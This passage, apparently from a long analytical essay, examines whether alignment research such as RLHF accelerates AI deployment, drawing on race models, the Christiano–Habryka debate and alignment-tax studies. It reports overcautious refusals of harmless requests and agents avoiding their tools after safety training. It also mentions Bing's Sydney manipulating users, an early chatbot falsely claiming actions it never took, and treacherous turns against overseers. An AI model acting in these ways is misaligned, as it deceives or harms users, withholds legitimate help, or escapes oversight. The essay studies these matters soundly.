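Competition can strengthen the effect. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe in which AI companies trade safety against performance. A safety breakthrough lets each company offer the same performance at lower risk, but it also lets each company accept more risk to beat its rivals, which can cancel the benefit entirely.

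Whether a safety breakthrough reduces risk depends on how close companies are to the limit of what they can build at reasonable cost. Companies well short of that limit can turn the extra safety into performance, but companies at the limit cannot, so for them a breakthrough reduces risk. The odd conclusion is that small safety improvements do the most good among companies that care little about safety, because those companies are already at the limit. Modeling Cooperation notes that the model leaves out the possibility that safety research itself extends the limit.

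In this model, a breakthrough raises total risk only if it works at every level of performance and the race uses a particular mathematical rule to pick the winner. Modeling Cooperation considers that combination highly unlikely in practice. The model therefore supports premise 2 to the extent that competition can erode the benefits of safety research, but it gives little support to the claim that such research usually does harm.

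In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find a reversal under different conditions. In their model, two states race for a decisive military or political advantage. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1. Losing the race reduces the loser's utility by less than 1, and how much less depends on how hostile the two states are.

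In one of their examples, hostility between two states is fairly low and one state is ahead. If the most capable version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, both states wait, and if the laggard catches up, they use only the weaker version. If the chance is below about 17%, both deploy their most capable version at once. A safety improvement that lowers the chance from 21% to 16% therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements reduce the danger, because both states are already deploying their most capable version.

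These figures describe the safest stable outcome, so real rivals could do worse. The reversal also occurs only if there is a weaker version that is quite safe and moderately effective, since otherwise the states have no safer alternative. Safety improvements start to help sooner when the states are more hostile to each other, because such states are willing to use dangerous versions anyway.

A more recent model points the other way. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies would voluntarily slow down, a course that the heads of several American AI companies endorsed in September 2026. Each company chooses a development speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the leading company's capability exceeds the threshold, both companies risk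 a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

Suppose this risk is constant above the threshold. Let α be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it falls as its rival's capability grows. Permanent restraint is unstable if the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), and unconditional racing is unstable if the risk is above (1 − g)α. Between these two cutoffs, either can persist.

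When α = 2, β = 1 and the risk is 0.45, a g of 0.5 gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, and the companies race. If safety research speeds up so that g is 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and restraint is stable and unconditional racing is not. Companies that keep pace with safety research now develop at 80% of full speed, so they have less to gain by racing ahead.

This does not refute the risk-compensation models, because safety research in the model encourages restraint if it moves the threshold faster, but encourages racing if it makes systems above the threshold less dangerous. With g at 0.8, cutting the risk from 0.45 to 0.15 would take it below the lower cutoff, and the companies would race again. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety advances at no cost to either company. They find restraint harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a long time before deploying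 them.

All these models let competition affect how much risk a developer accepts, whereas Critch's X is fixed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. A laboratory game differs greatly from a company's launch decision, but the result suggests that X falls when a developer is behind.

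Competition can also raise X. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical study of companies that build products on another firm's language model, finds that competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. That benchmark is not the same as what is best for society, and the incentive is probably weaker for harms that customers neither see nor bear.

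The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* reverses premise 2. It argues that new safeguards slow the cautious companies that adopt them, so reckless companies take the lead. On this view, the harm comes from the slowdown, and the remedy is to make every company adopt the safeguards.

### What limits the use of AI agents

Surveys of people who build agents offer more direct evidence about deployment. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that reliability was the main obstacle to development. In its survey, 38% of practitioners gave top priority to core technical performance, which included reliability, robustness and scalability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

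This favours Critch on an important point. If customers require a minimum of several qualities, research on reliability brings launches forward only where a lack of reliability is delaying them, as it seems to have been for many of these teams. But 38% is far from all of them, and the category includes more than reliability. The respondents were also mostly building on existing models, so their answers are weak evidence of how the developers of those models decide to release them. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which summarises the same research, reports that 70% relied on prompting off-the-shelf models.

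According to *Measuring Agents in Production*, the teams had deployed their agents anyway by restricting what the agents could do. In 68% of cases, an agent took no more than about ten steps before a person intervened. Some agents wrote bug reports for engineers but could not change the live system. Others served only the company's own staff, who could spot errors quickly and were harmed less by them. Agents that dealt with outsiders often had to follow a fixed sequence of actions or get a person's approval at critical steps.

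For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers who used agents despite the agents' mistakes. The developers made up for some of this unreliability by setting limits in advance, planning tasks with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results.

This is closer to Christiano's picture, since the teams accepted less reliable software in exchange for something else. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 research agenda, similarly describes design decisions as trade-offs between safety and cost, speed or reasoning ability, and recommends measuring both sides of each. But limiting autonomy also suggests a version of the fixed threshold that Critch could accept. A team might require the same success rate for every job and give the agent only jobs short enough for it to reach that rate.

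Suppose a team wants an agent to finish 90% of its jobs without an error. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the agent can take ten steps before someone has to check its work, because 0.99^10 is about 0.90. If research raises the success rate to 99.9%, the agent can take about 105 steps between checks. The team has then used the whole improvement to remove about nine-tenths of the human checks, so one job in ten still goes wrong and the agent launched no earlier.

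## How much did RLHF speed up AI?

RLHF is a useful case for judging how much alignment research speeds up deployment. Researchers worried about AI catastrophe did much of the early work on it, and OpenAI then used it in ChatGPT. Christiano led part of that early work. In 2023 he publicly debated its downsides with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and the two ended up comparing estimates of how many weeks RLHF had sped up AI by.

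### From the 2017 paper to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered starting with an experiment in which a program stood in for the human raters, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real human feedback would be more persuasive. The resulting 2017 paper, on game-playing programs and simulated robots, was more successful than he expected.

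Applying RLHF to language models took longer. A prototype that Christiano built with Alec Radford in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year and started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021. A group led by Ryan Lowe used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions instead of just continuing the user's text.

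John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, described its development to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024). He had worked on a system that answered questions using a web browser, and concluded that the next version should hold conversations because people want to ask follow-up questions. His team built it on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022, and let friends and family try it before the public release that November. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January.

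### Christiano's defence

Christiano defended his work on RLHF that same January. He had never expected the basic method to be enough, because people often cannot tell whether an action will have good consequences, and a capable system might behave well until it can overpower its overseers, which researchers call a treacherous turn. But he thought the simplest plausible plans for alignment all have people judge a model's actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train the model to act in ways they rate highly. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to dismissed such plans because human judgments are expensive, so they took little interest in the deeper problems. He developed RLHF to get people working on those problems.

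In his view, it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems without first solving the basic ones. Few people will work on a speculative flaw in RLHF if nobody has built RLHF and models still have plenty of ordinary faults. Once researchers have a working system, they can check whether the failures they predicted occur. He also thought much earlier alignment research would be necessary only if learning from human feedback took an impractical number of judgments, so it was worth finding out whether it did.

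More ambitious alignment proposals also reuse RLHF's components. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. Both methods learn a reward from an overseer whose time is expensive, and Christiano considers both plausible for systems somewhat more capable than humans. He also valued the engineering experience gained from RLHF. Yudkowsky often rejects alignment plans as too complicated to work, but Christiano thinks some of these plans are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters.

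Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that developers could fix many obvious faults with cruder methods. He expected RLHF to matter more to companies over time, but thought they would have built it by then anyway. He expected safety researchers to account for a small part of overall AI progress, since there are few of them and they are not trying to accelerate it.

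He also objected to slowing AI by leaving it worse at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. That might keep taxes down, but it is a poor way to reduce the harm they do. The comparison is a good argument against deliberately holding back alignment research, but a weaker one against Critch, who did not propose holding it back and mainly advised researchers that other work would help more.

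Christiano wrote that studying or improving RLHF is not automatically alignment work, or necessarily net positive, and that researchers should be able to say which important failure their work addresses. He favoured work on rare but very harmful failures, on answers that human raters cannot easily judge, and on models that seem to have information they leave out of their answers to users.

Christiano also wanted researchers to produce small laboratory examples of treacherous turns. A commenter worried that this could advance capabilities too. For instance, to show a convincing betrayal, researchers might have to reward a system for exploring its surroundings, which could make it more capable in general. Christiano replied that they could give a weak system a weak overseer, so that it would have the motive and opportunity to betray it without any new abilities.

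### A few days

In a footnote added long after the original post, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

The two figures are consistent, since a 0.2% speed-up over four years (1,461 days) saves about three days and a 0.4% speed-up saves about six. The saving is smaller if research moves faster later on, because the field would then do the same work in less time. The ranking is also plausible, because a hundred people who each added 0.3% would together account for only about 30% of progress.

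But this estimate covers one person's contribution, which included work other than RLHF. The effect of RLHF itself could be much larger. Habryka's criticism was about RLHF, and ChatGPT in particular.

### Habryka's $10 billion

Habryka did not understand how Christiano could call RLHF unimportant to the bottom line just after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

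Habryka also doubted that RLHF had been inevitable. He said that in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (actually about two and a half years), no other company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system. He did not count Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. For two years he had been telling people that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. As he remembered, they denied that the obstacle was significant, but did not claim that others would do the work anyway. Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to build RLHF sooner or later.

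Christiano called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. If ChatGPT had that large an effect, he asked, how much was left to credit to OpenAI's existence, the decisions of Google's leaders, better chips or GPT-3? He suspected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would explain far more variation in investment than there was.

To reach this number, Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including large companies' internal spending. He thought it could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. Product success would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and the $10 billion he attributed to ChatGPT is 8% to 20% of that. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so RLHF's share could be as low as $5 billion.

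Christiano had not realised that Habryka was counting investment so broadly. An extra $10 billion is 5% of $200 billion or 2% of $500 billion, and he was willing to accept an increase of that size. He also partly withdrew his objection about credit, because independent effects add up in variance rather than in size. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent events could each push it up or down by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

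He then estimated that a 2–5% increase in total investment might bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, by one to two weeks. If the increase lasted only one year, he guessed less than a week. His estimate for all the effects of the ChatGPT release was one to four weeks.

If progress rose in proportion to spending, a 2–5% increase for one year would save 1 to 2.6 weeks. Christiano's lower figure implies that extra money buys less progress than the money already being spent. That is reasonable if companies cannot quickly hire more skilled researchers.

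Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and so would speed up AGI three to five times as much per dollar. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, because he also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

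| What is being estimated | Whose guess | How much sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| 2–5% more AI investment for one year | Christiano | Less than 1 week |
| 2–5% more total AI investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
| The ChatGPT release | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The ChatGPT release | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

The two men disagreed by a factor of about four to eight, much less than the start of the exchange suggested. Both were guessing, and they shared an uncertain starting point. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high, and guessed that the major companies would together invest about $50 billion in 2023. An extra $10 billion would be a 20% increase on that total. But Habryka's method would then attribute only $12.5 billion to all new products, so he would also have to lower his figure for ChatGPT.

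Habryka's biggest worry, which can't be measured in weeks, was that ChatGPT had brought Google and Microsoft fully into the race. He considered both less careful than the leading AI labs of the time, and he expected regulation to be much harder to pass with two such large companies committed to AI. A commenter suggested that regulation might instead become easier to pass, because big companies might welcome rules that they could afford to follow and smaller rivals could not, and because sudden advances might increase public support for it.

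This part of Habryka's case is the closest to Critch's. Critch worries about a world with many powerful actors, and a product that draws in new ones could make that world more dangerous even if it doesn't make AGI arrive sooner. Neither Habryka nor Christiano estimated how much risk the new competitors added.

### Was RLHF the reason for ChatGPT's success?

Christiano gave other reasons for ChatGPT's success. It was easy to try, and OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to users, whereas its earlier models were mainly for software developers. Few people had noticed how good GPT-3 was, or how much language models had improved since, so they were bound to be surprised at some point, probably by GPT-4 if not before. He thought a version trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

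Two of OpenAI's models allow a rough comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human-written answers and the model outputs that raters scored highest. It trained text-davinci-003, released two days before ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between the two models.

Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* (2022) found that the difference between the newer model and the older one depended on how people used them. When the prompt contained four worked examples, the older model correctly classified 229 of 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral, and the newer one 218. Without examples, the newer model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the older one's, and about equal to the older one's accuracy with examples. The newer model was also much better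 at rhyming verse, but its one-sentence summaries averaged 42 words, against 23 for the older model. Scale was not a neutral judge, because it had supplied human feedback to OpenAI for the newer model.

A developer who knew to put examples in the prompt therefore gained little from the newer model on this task. Most people just type a question, and for them the improvement could be large. This supports Habryka's view, since ChatGPT was a product for the public.

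The two models in the comparison may differ in more than RLHF, because OpenAI said that even models trained by the same method might have different training data. The older model had also already learned from human ratings, which OpenAI used to choose outputs for it to imitate. The comparison therefore mostly measures what reinforcement learning adds once a company has collected people's preferences, and it provides little evidence about preference learning in general. Critch's low score was for preference learning as a whole, and a chatbot trained without any human judgments of its answers might have been much worse than either model.

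Commenters disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's appeal came from its interface. One thought that journalists and investors would have been just as excited by a chatbot built with cruder methods, as long as it was free and convenient. Another had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, with poor results, and found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation on the day it came out.

Patel later asked Schulman whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT with the fine-tuning service OpenAI sold. Schulman answered that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come "pretty close" without reinforcement learning, but that the work would have been "non-trivial". One round of training on human-written conversations would not have been enough. People would have had to edit the model's own answers and retrain it on them several times, a process he compared to reinforcement learning.

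This supports Christiano's view that RLHF had a workable substitute. But the substitute was harder than imitating a set of good dialogues, as Habryka had suspected, and it still relied on people correcting the model's answers. Some fixes needed little data. Schulman said that early versions of the chatbot claimed to have sent emails or called taxis, and that about 30 examples were enough to teach it that it could not do such things.

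Schulman's account also casts doubt on Habryka's claim that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT used a newer underlying model, which Schulman's team found was good at both language and code. The chat format also made training easier, because the people writing and rating answers already had an intuitive idea of what a helpful robot should be like, but found it much harder to say what it meant to continue a piece of text helpfully.

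### What Sydney's behaviour shows

One commenter suggested that RLHF might do more to prevent bad answers than to produce good ones, and that companies care most about bad answers when they decide whether to release a product. A possible example came soon afterwards, in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became hostile or manipulative, and some users reported that it urged them to leave their spouses.

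Habryka treated Sydney as evidence of what happens without RLHF. He believed Microsoft had used the next-best method for a few months and ended up with an "economically unviable" product, and he predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

He was relying on the writer Gwern Branwen's theory that Microsoft had hurriedly trained an early version of GPT-4 to imitate sample conversations. Sydney often repeated itself, as models without RLHF tend to, and its behaviour got stranger as a conversation went on, whereas ChatGPT usually recovered. Gwern also noticed that a Microsoft manager who described the chatbot's safety work at length mentioned fine-tuning and automatic classifiers but not RLHF.

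Microsoft later confirmed the part of this theory about which model Bing used. Fortune (2023) reported the company's statement that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks. Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* (2023) says that OpenAI had shared its next-generation model with the company the previous summer. Gwern took the GPT-4 announcement as confirmation that Sydney had not had RLHF, but Microsoft had not said how the model was trained.

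There is also evidence that Microsoft was in a hurry. *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (Dixit, 2023) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had advised against releasing a chatbot based on the unfinished model so soon. According to the newspaper's sources, OpenAI thought the model needed more training and that reducing its bizarre answers would take time. *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (Madhyamam, 2026) summarised a New Yorker investigation which found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022, against OpenAI's advice and without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. These reports make Gwern's theory more likely, but they do not establish that Microsoft skipped RLHF.

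Even if it did, Sydney may be a poor example of what other methods can do. A commenter pointed out that text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA, neither of which used RLHF, did not repeat themselves as Sydney did, and concluded that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. GPT-4 may also have been harder to control. Schulman told Patel that OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs" too, even though they were trained with the same methods as its instruction-following models, including reinforcement learning.

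Sydney is also evidence against the view that companies need better alignment to deploy. If Habryka was right about the training, Microsoft released a GPT-4 chatbot without RLHF and against its partner's advice. When the chatbot misbehaved, Microsoft restricted its answers and the length of conversations but kept it running. The lack of RLHF may have made the product worse, but it did not delay the launch. RLHF could still have hastened the launch indirectly, through ChatGPT. Gwern thought ChatGPT's success had turned an ordinary Microsoft project into a rush to beat Google.

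### Inevitable or harmful

A commenter on Christiano's defence argued that his work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI.

Christiano replied that doing things sooner and differently matters, and that most work in science and engineering has only this kind of effect. He argued that by the commenter's logic, scaling up language models did not speed up AGI either, since someone would have done it eventually. He added that if RLHF did depend on his work, one would still have to compare the harm with the benefits.

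The earlier formula for net benefit was k × (b − h), where k is the share of the work that others would not soon have supplied, b is the risk removed, and h is the risk added. The commenter assumed that h is greater than b. Without that assumption, a large k does not make the work harmful.

Christiano's point about doing things sooner suggests a refinement. He said that his team had worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, and that companies would have developed it once it did. If so, safety researchers might have gained years of experience with the method while products arrived only weeks earlier. The benefit and the harm then need separate shares:

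net benefit = (k₁ × b) − (k₂ × h)

Suppose the benefit b is 3 and the harm h is 5. If half of each depended on starting early, the early work does net harm of 1. But if 60% of the benefit and only 10% of the harm depended on starting early, the early work has a net benefit of 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3. Early work on a method can be worthwhile even if the method does more harm than good overall.

There is some evidence that k₂ was small. Christiano thought Schulman's team would have built RLHF or something equally good without him, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after seeing GPT-3. Schulman confirmed to Patel that GPT-3 had made him and his team change direction. Habryka found this example unconvincing, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka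 wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations with no link to Christiano. Google had built chatbots independently, but Schulman remembered them as mostly for fun, with the model playing a character, rather than for practical work.

Christiano gave the best reason to think that k₁ was small too. Most research meant to build on RLHF did not work well until there were models later than GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to produce interesting results with a fairly small version of GPT-3, and he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on other things and waited for companies to develop RLHF. He also thought the strongest case that his team had done harm was that people worried about safety had helped train language models at all, with or without RLHF.

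In an October 2023 interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano*, Christiano said his work on RLHF had been "mostly a case of acceleration", since he thought someone would have developed it eventually. He now guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had been net negative, but less harmful than a general speed-up of AI because it had also got governments talking about the technology. He still thought alignment research would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI by a year.

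Christiano also told Patel that if faster progress were bad only because it left less time for alignment research, then alignment research could never do net harm. It could do so only if society were also using the time for other preparations, such as making policy, which is what Critch wants the time for. But Christiano's claim is too strong, because a result that saves alignment researchers a week of work but brings powerful AI forward by a month leaves them about three weeks worse off. If half of ChatGPT's effect is credited to RLHF, Habryka's figures imply that the technique would have to save the whole field four to eight weeks of work to make up for the lost time.

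## The alignment tax: does cheaper alignment help or hasten?

Companies adopted RLHF without any law requiring it, because customers preferred the models it produced. They can have less reason to adopt other alignment methods. The alignment tax is the extra cost, or loss of performance, from building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax*, Christiano distinguishes between paying the tax and reducing it. Developers can pay it out of conviction or because they have agreed to pay it together. Researchers can reduce it by making existing kinds of AI easier to align or by speeding up work on kinds that are already easy to align. Critch's argument casts doubt on reducing the tax, since doing so may also speed up deployment.

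### Lost performance, extra work and delay

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team, describes three burdens of alignment in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The performance tax is how much worse alignment makes a model at some task. The development tax is what the company spends on researchers, computing and human raters. The time-to-deployment tax is the time needed to turn a newly trained model into one that is aligned enough to release.

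Leike suggests measuring the performance tax in computing power. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart, it needs twice the computing, a tax of 100%. If it needs four attempts at one task in ten and a single attempt at the rest, it uses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times as much, a tax of 30%. (His post gives 40%, but that counts the first attempt twice.)

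He guessed that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, but by the time of ChatGPT, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three because it could reuse code and data. He did not expect existing methods to keep working as models improve, since people will struggle to judge answers to very hard tasks.

Cutting the delay speeds up deployment almost by definition. If a company refuses to release a model until it is aligned, then finishing alignment six months sooner leaves society six months less before the release. Cutting the other two taxes has a less direct effect. A better model attracts more customers, and money saved on development can go towards anything, including the next model.

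### Why a low tax works both ways

The standard argument for a low alignment tax is that developers will skip methods whose tax is too high. If several companies offer equally capable models, customers will choose whichever does their task best, and Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. He points to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and became less popular than either, though he acknowledges that the products also differed in other ways. A company without rivals also has reasons to avoid the tax, because worse models are worth less and each day of delay means lost sales. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on adding alignment data to a model's initial training, counts complexity as part of the tax, so developers are more likely to adopt a method that fits into their existing process.

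The acceleration argument starts from the same fact. If a method imposes no alignment tax or improves the product, companies will adopt it widely, and they can also sell their product sooner. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic made this connection in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), where they wrote that aligned models would probably be more "user-friendly and deployable" than raw ones. They saw this as good news because it left little reason to deploy an unaligned model.

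An example with invented numbers shows when each effect is larger. Suppose one developer is cautious and another is hasty, and a method cuts the risk of catastrophe from each system from 2% to 0.5%. The cautious developer will use the method if it reduces performance by at most 10%, and the hasty one will use it only if it doesn't reduce performance. A developer using the method launches a month later for every 5% of performance lost and a month earlier for every 5% gained. Each month of earlier launch adds 0.2 percentage points of risk per system because society is less prepared, and each month of delay removes the same amount.

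| Tax on performance | Who uses the method | Risk from the systems | Launch dates | Risk from timing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Neither | 4.0% | Unchanged | 0 | 4.0% |
| 5% | Cautious developer | 2.5% | Cautious developer one month later | −0.2 | 2.3% |
| 0% | Both | 1.0% | Unchanged | 0 | 1.0% |
| −10% | Both | 1.0% | Both two months earlier | +0.8 | 1.8% |
| −20% | Both | 1.0% | Both four months earlier | +1.6 | 2.6% |

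Cutting the tax helps as long as it persuades another developer to use the method. Once both use it, making it more profitable only brings the launches forward. Even in the last row, the world is still safer than if neither developer used the method. The earlier launches would outweigh the benefit only if each came more than seven and a half months sooner, because the method removes 1.5 points of risk per system and each month earlier adds 0.2.

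The answer depends heavily on how much risk the method removes. If it fixes only faults that customers would notice and removes just 0.1 points of risk, launching half a month earlier cancels the benefit. The answer also depends on whether a better product launches earlier at all, which depends on launch thresholds. For ordinary preference training, the leading companies are already in the lower rows of the table, since they use it whether or not anyone makes it cheaper.

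### The first measurements

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), explicitly aims for a low alignment tax, because developers might not adopt a technique with a high one. The final RLHF run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day). Training GPT-3 took 3,640, so the RLHF run added about 1.6%. Leike's figure of 5–20% is higher because it also covers staff and raters.

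Raters preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The InstructGPT paper concludes that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did. A company could therefore offer a better product with a much smaller model, which is the kind of commercial benefit that worries Critch.

RLHF made the model worse at translation and some reading tests. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some pretraining text into the RLHF stage. A stronger penalty for straying from the starting model worked less well and never fully restored performance on the reading tests.

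InstructGPT's low alignment tax applied to making the model serve its user. The model usually followed instructions even when they could cause harm, and when asked to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. A method like this can impose almost no tax on the developer and still leave bystanders worse off.

Anthropic found that the tax depended on the size of the model. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reported that modest interventions helped larger models more and did not harm their performance. Bai and colleagues then applied RLHF to models with up to 52 billion parameters and averaged their scores on seven tests of knowledge, language and reasoning. Small models got much worse. After RLHF, models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on questions without worked examples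 and equally well on questions with them. Bai and colleagues called this an "alignment bonus" and warned that studying only small models could lead to false conclusions about large ones.

The study's raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the two conflicted. A reward model trained mainly to recognise one did much worse than chance at recognising the other. Models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained for both.

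### Reasoning models and agents

The alignment tax returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. One set contained a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, and the other contained long reasoning that led to a refusal. The table gives the model's average accuracy on three math and science tests and the share of 1,000 harmful questions it answered harmfully.

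| Stage of training | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After short refusals as well | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoned refusals instead | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals made the model almost entirely safe on this test, but left it worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. The safety training took only ten minutes on eight high-end chips. The development tax was therefore close to zero but the performance tax was severe, so a single figure for the alignment tax would be misleading.

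*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces much of that loss to safety examples written in a style unlike the model's own. Rewriting the short refusals to match the model's style raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with training on the originals. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) changed the model's behaviour only at the words that matter for safety. It needed 100 harmful examples, less than 1% of the data earlier methods used, and the model's general ability barely fell.

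*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prevent the conflict between safety and reasoning during training. Each batch of examples gives a direction in which to move the model's parameters. When the direction that improves safety would worsen reasoning, the method removes the conflicting part. For example, if better reasoning lies to the east, and better safety lies two steps north and one step west, the method takes only the two steps north. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on the safety tests rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its general average fell from 65.5 to 64.8. A 14-billion-parameter model became safer and gained half a point of general ability.

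Those averages don't include refusals of harmless requests, a drawback that customers would notice. After training, the smaller model refused 22.3% of harmless test requests, up from 4.7%. Without extra training to prevent such refusals, it refused 47.7%.

The best evidence for a bonus comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They compared it with a model trained with the same amount of computing on only the usual data. The new model did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests. It also scored 4.7 percentage points higher on a test of graduate-level science and 7.1 points higher on a test of realistic software engineering. Refusals in everyday conversations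 rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of the ten alignment and health tests in this comparison, while rewarding the beneficial traits significantly improved seven. This supports Critch's suspicion that learning to please the user does little for broader safety. But it shows that a developer can train for broader safety directly, with little alignment tax. The seven-point gain in software engineering would also help sell the product, so the experiment does not ease the worry that a lower tax speeds deployment.

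Results for agents are more mixed. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), safety training cut a small model's score on tasks with several rounds of tool use from 64% to 17%, because the model had learned to refuse or avoid using its tools. The original tests of this training method had shown little loss, but they used easier tasks. *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports better results from correcting an agent's reasoning just before it acts. All nine models became more useful, and safety improved or held steady in seven. GPT-5.5 lost the most safety, becoming 3.9 points less safe and 9.2 points more useful. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

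### Alignment scores and general capability

If alignment and capability rise together, an alignment score may just measure capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 26 chat models. It combined twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the direction in which the models' results varied most, then compared how that score and each safety benchmark ranked the models. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

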